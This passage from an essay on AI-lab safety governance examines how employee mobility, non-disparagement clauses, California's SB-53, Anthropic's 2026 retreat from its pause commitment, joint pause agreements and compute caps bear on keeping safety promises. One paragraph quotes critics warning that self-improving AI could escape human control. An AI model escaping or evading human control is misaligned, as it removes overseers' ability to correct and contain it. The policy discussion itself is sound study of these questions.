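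Even four months can help, because companies can fix many software flaws in that time if someone warns them privately. A rival would also take longer to adopt a complicated technique.

### How the freedom to leave can help

Movement can also strengthen a promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He calls this part of a "Race to the Top", in which labs compete to be more responsible.

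This evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits, and it is evidence of interest in a practice, not of adoption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to help them get the job, which would give other companies a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits.

Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found that most companies' promises on governance were far weaker than the best available. If recruits' preferences were as powerful as Amodei suggests, more companies should have copied the governance promises that are easy to make. This is only a rough check, because few recruits may ask about internal audits, or many of the twelve companies may not compete with Anthropic for the same people.

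Staff can also resign to punish a lab that breaks its word. The threat is more believable in California than in London, where a non-compete might keep a departing DeepMind researcher out of the field for a year. A non-compete that slows the loss of secrets can therefore make it easier for a lab to break a safety promise.

A resignation does more damage to a lab's reputation if the person can explain it publicly. Until 2024, this was risky at OpenAI, whose exit agreements included a non-disparagement clause. Departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the clause, could lose their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public in May 2024, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back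 their equity and released most of them from the clause.

The agreements could have kept the public from learning about a broken promise. For example, OpenAI failed to give its superalignment team the computing power it had announced, and a former team member who had signed would have been in breach if she had publicly criticised the company for this. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop using such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk. They also asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, regulators and independent experts.

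Anthropic now promises in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and can send the report to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy. These are single-lab commitments too, so Anthropic could change them.

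California's SB-53 protects staff who work on safety risks when they report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act, and their employer can't withdraw that protection. These staff can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. A company breaches the act if it ignores its own published safety framework, so an evaluator can report her lab for skipping a test that the framework promised.

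These rules may not cover an engineer who trains models, even if she sees the same thing, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of law. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The act makes a published promise harder to break in secret, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

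Letting more employees see the evidence makes a broken promise harder to hide, but it also spreads sensitive knowledge. Anthropic says it will show the unredacted versions of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misleads readers. Suppose one of these reports reveals that a model has a dangerous ability. If each of 200 readers has a 10% chance of leaving for a rival within a year, and each one who leaves has a 5% chance of passing on the information, the chance of a leak that year is about 63%. The company could reduce the damage by describing the ability without explaining how to produce it.

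### Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, in the third version of the policy. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research group GovAI, the original policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities and listed the safeguards that each required. If the safeguards weren't ready before a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying that model.

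The promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, for any competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that many people still thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

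The new policy justifies the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice for itself is bad for all of them together. If one lab paused while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy states that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that making such commitments alone made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

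Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A pause based on such unclear results would be unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act. The federal government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for the most capable models. The announcement cites RAND's conclusion that its highest level of security is "currently not possible".

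Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Aschenbrenner argued that a lab needs a lead to slow down without falling behind. When know-how spreads quickly, that lead shrinks, which makes the collective action argument stronger. But the argument depends on the careful lab using its lead to slow down and improve safety. If it never does, staying ahead mostly helps its business.

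Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing safeguards. It will also publish risk reports every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Its remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. If it has a highly capable model (roughly, one that can replace or greatly speed up its own researchers) and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. That promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so every engineer who helps a rival catch up shortens the promised delay.

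Anthropic will also delay such a model if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk and its own safeguards are weaker. This could prevent one lab from undercutting the rest. But if every lab made the same conditional promise, each could wait for the others to show that they had contained the risk.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then became more positive. They thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also regrets the loss of firm commitments but argues that it is better to break them officially than silently.

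Other critics were harsher. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also Guillaume Verdon, known for wanting faster AI development, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face.

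The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", without saying which ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cite the February decision. "Quietly" is inaccurate, because Anthropic announced that change with a long public explanation. The charge that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract employees matters more here. If engineers join a lab because of a promise and the lab later drops it, they have made the lab more capable without securing the protection they came for. They can leave again, but much of what they taught their colleagues stays at the lab.

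Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the delay in pretraining. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A lab can evidently pause without having promised to, but without a promise, competitors can't plan around the pause and staff can't hold the company to it.

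The shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The rise is only weak evidence that investors welcome pauses, because Amodei had also proposed a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

### Binding the next employer too

If every lab that might hire an engineer had made the same promise, she would take her knowledge to a company with the same restrictions. Staff movement could also help enforce a joint commitment, because each lab would employ people who knew how the others worked and still had friends there. Someone who had seen a secret training run at her old lab could tell the authorities or whoever monitored the agreement.

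An agreement among labs to pause would need to include every lab close to the dangerous capability, set a precise trigger for the pause, and have some way to check that members had stopped. If each of five labs independently had a 90% chance of keeping its word for a year, the chance that all five did would be 59%. Start-ups founded by people who had left those labs would begin outside the agreement, so it would need a way to bring them in quickly.

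Labs would also need to know that a joint pause was legal. Felstead suggests modelling legislation on existing rules for information sharing and joint research. Under American law, companies sued over a registered research venture already face damages only for the actual harm, instead of the usual three times that amount. An agreement to stop work would probably need stronger protection, since it restricts output more directly than joint research does.

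A law could bind every lab, including start-ups and unwilling competitors. SB-53 covers all large developers, but mostly requires them to follow frameworks they wrote themselves. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than two years' base pay for the head of preparedness job OpenAI advertised. To enforce a pause, a law would need minimum standards, officials who understand the models well enough to apply those standards, and penalties larger than what a lab could gain by ignoring the pause.

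In his essay, Amodei proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to slow the most advanced development. A company may be willing to go further if its competitors must do the same. For example, Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, but according to Parekh, Amodei's proposed speed limit would require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

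Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules than the federal government. A state law alone could leave gaps if labs moved their work elsewhere, and an American law would have the same problem abroad. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. It is uncertain how long safety research will take, but if American labs are only six to twelve months ahead, the US government can't give them many years without losing that lead or reaching an agreement with China.

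Limits on computing power could work even if know-how has spread, because an engineer can't train a very large model without thousands of specialised chips. Governments can count chips and inspect data centres. To enforce limits, they would also need records of who buys and rents the chips, a way to measure how much computing a training run uses, and cooperation from the few countries that make the most advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills in Congress about chips.

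Regulators could estimate how much computing a training run uses with the earlier formula, which gives about 6 × 10²³ operations for DeepMind's Chinchilla. SB-53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times as many. A stricter law could cap training runs at a similar figure.

A fixed ceiling on training compute would gradually weaken as training methods improved. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a lab under the ceiling could after two years build a model that would previously have needed eight times as much computing. Engineers who moved between labs would spread the better methods, so regulators would have to lower the ceiling regularly to keep the same level of ability out of reach.

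Computing limits would do little about a dangerous insight that needs only modest extra training, because an engineer could apply it to an open-weight model with far less computing than any practical limit would forbid. Developers can't recall copies of a model's weights after releasing them, so a law to prevent this would have to require them to test beforehand how easily someone could add a dangerous ability to the model.
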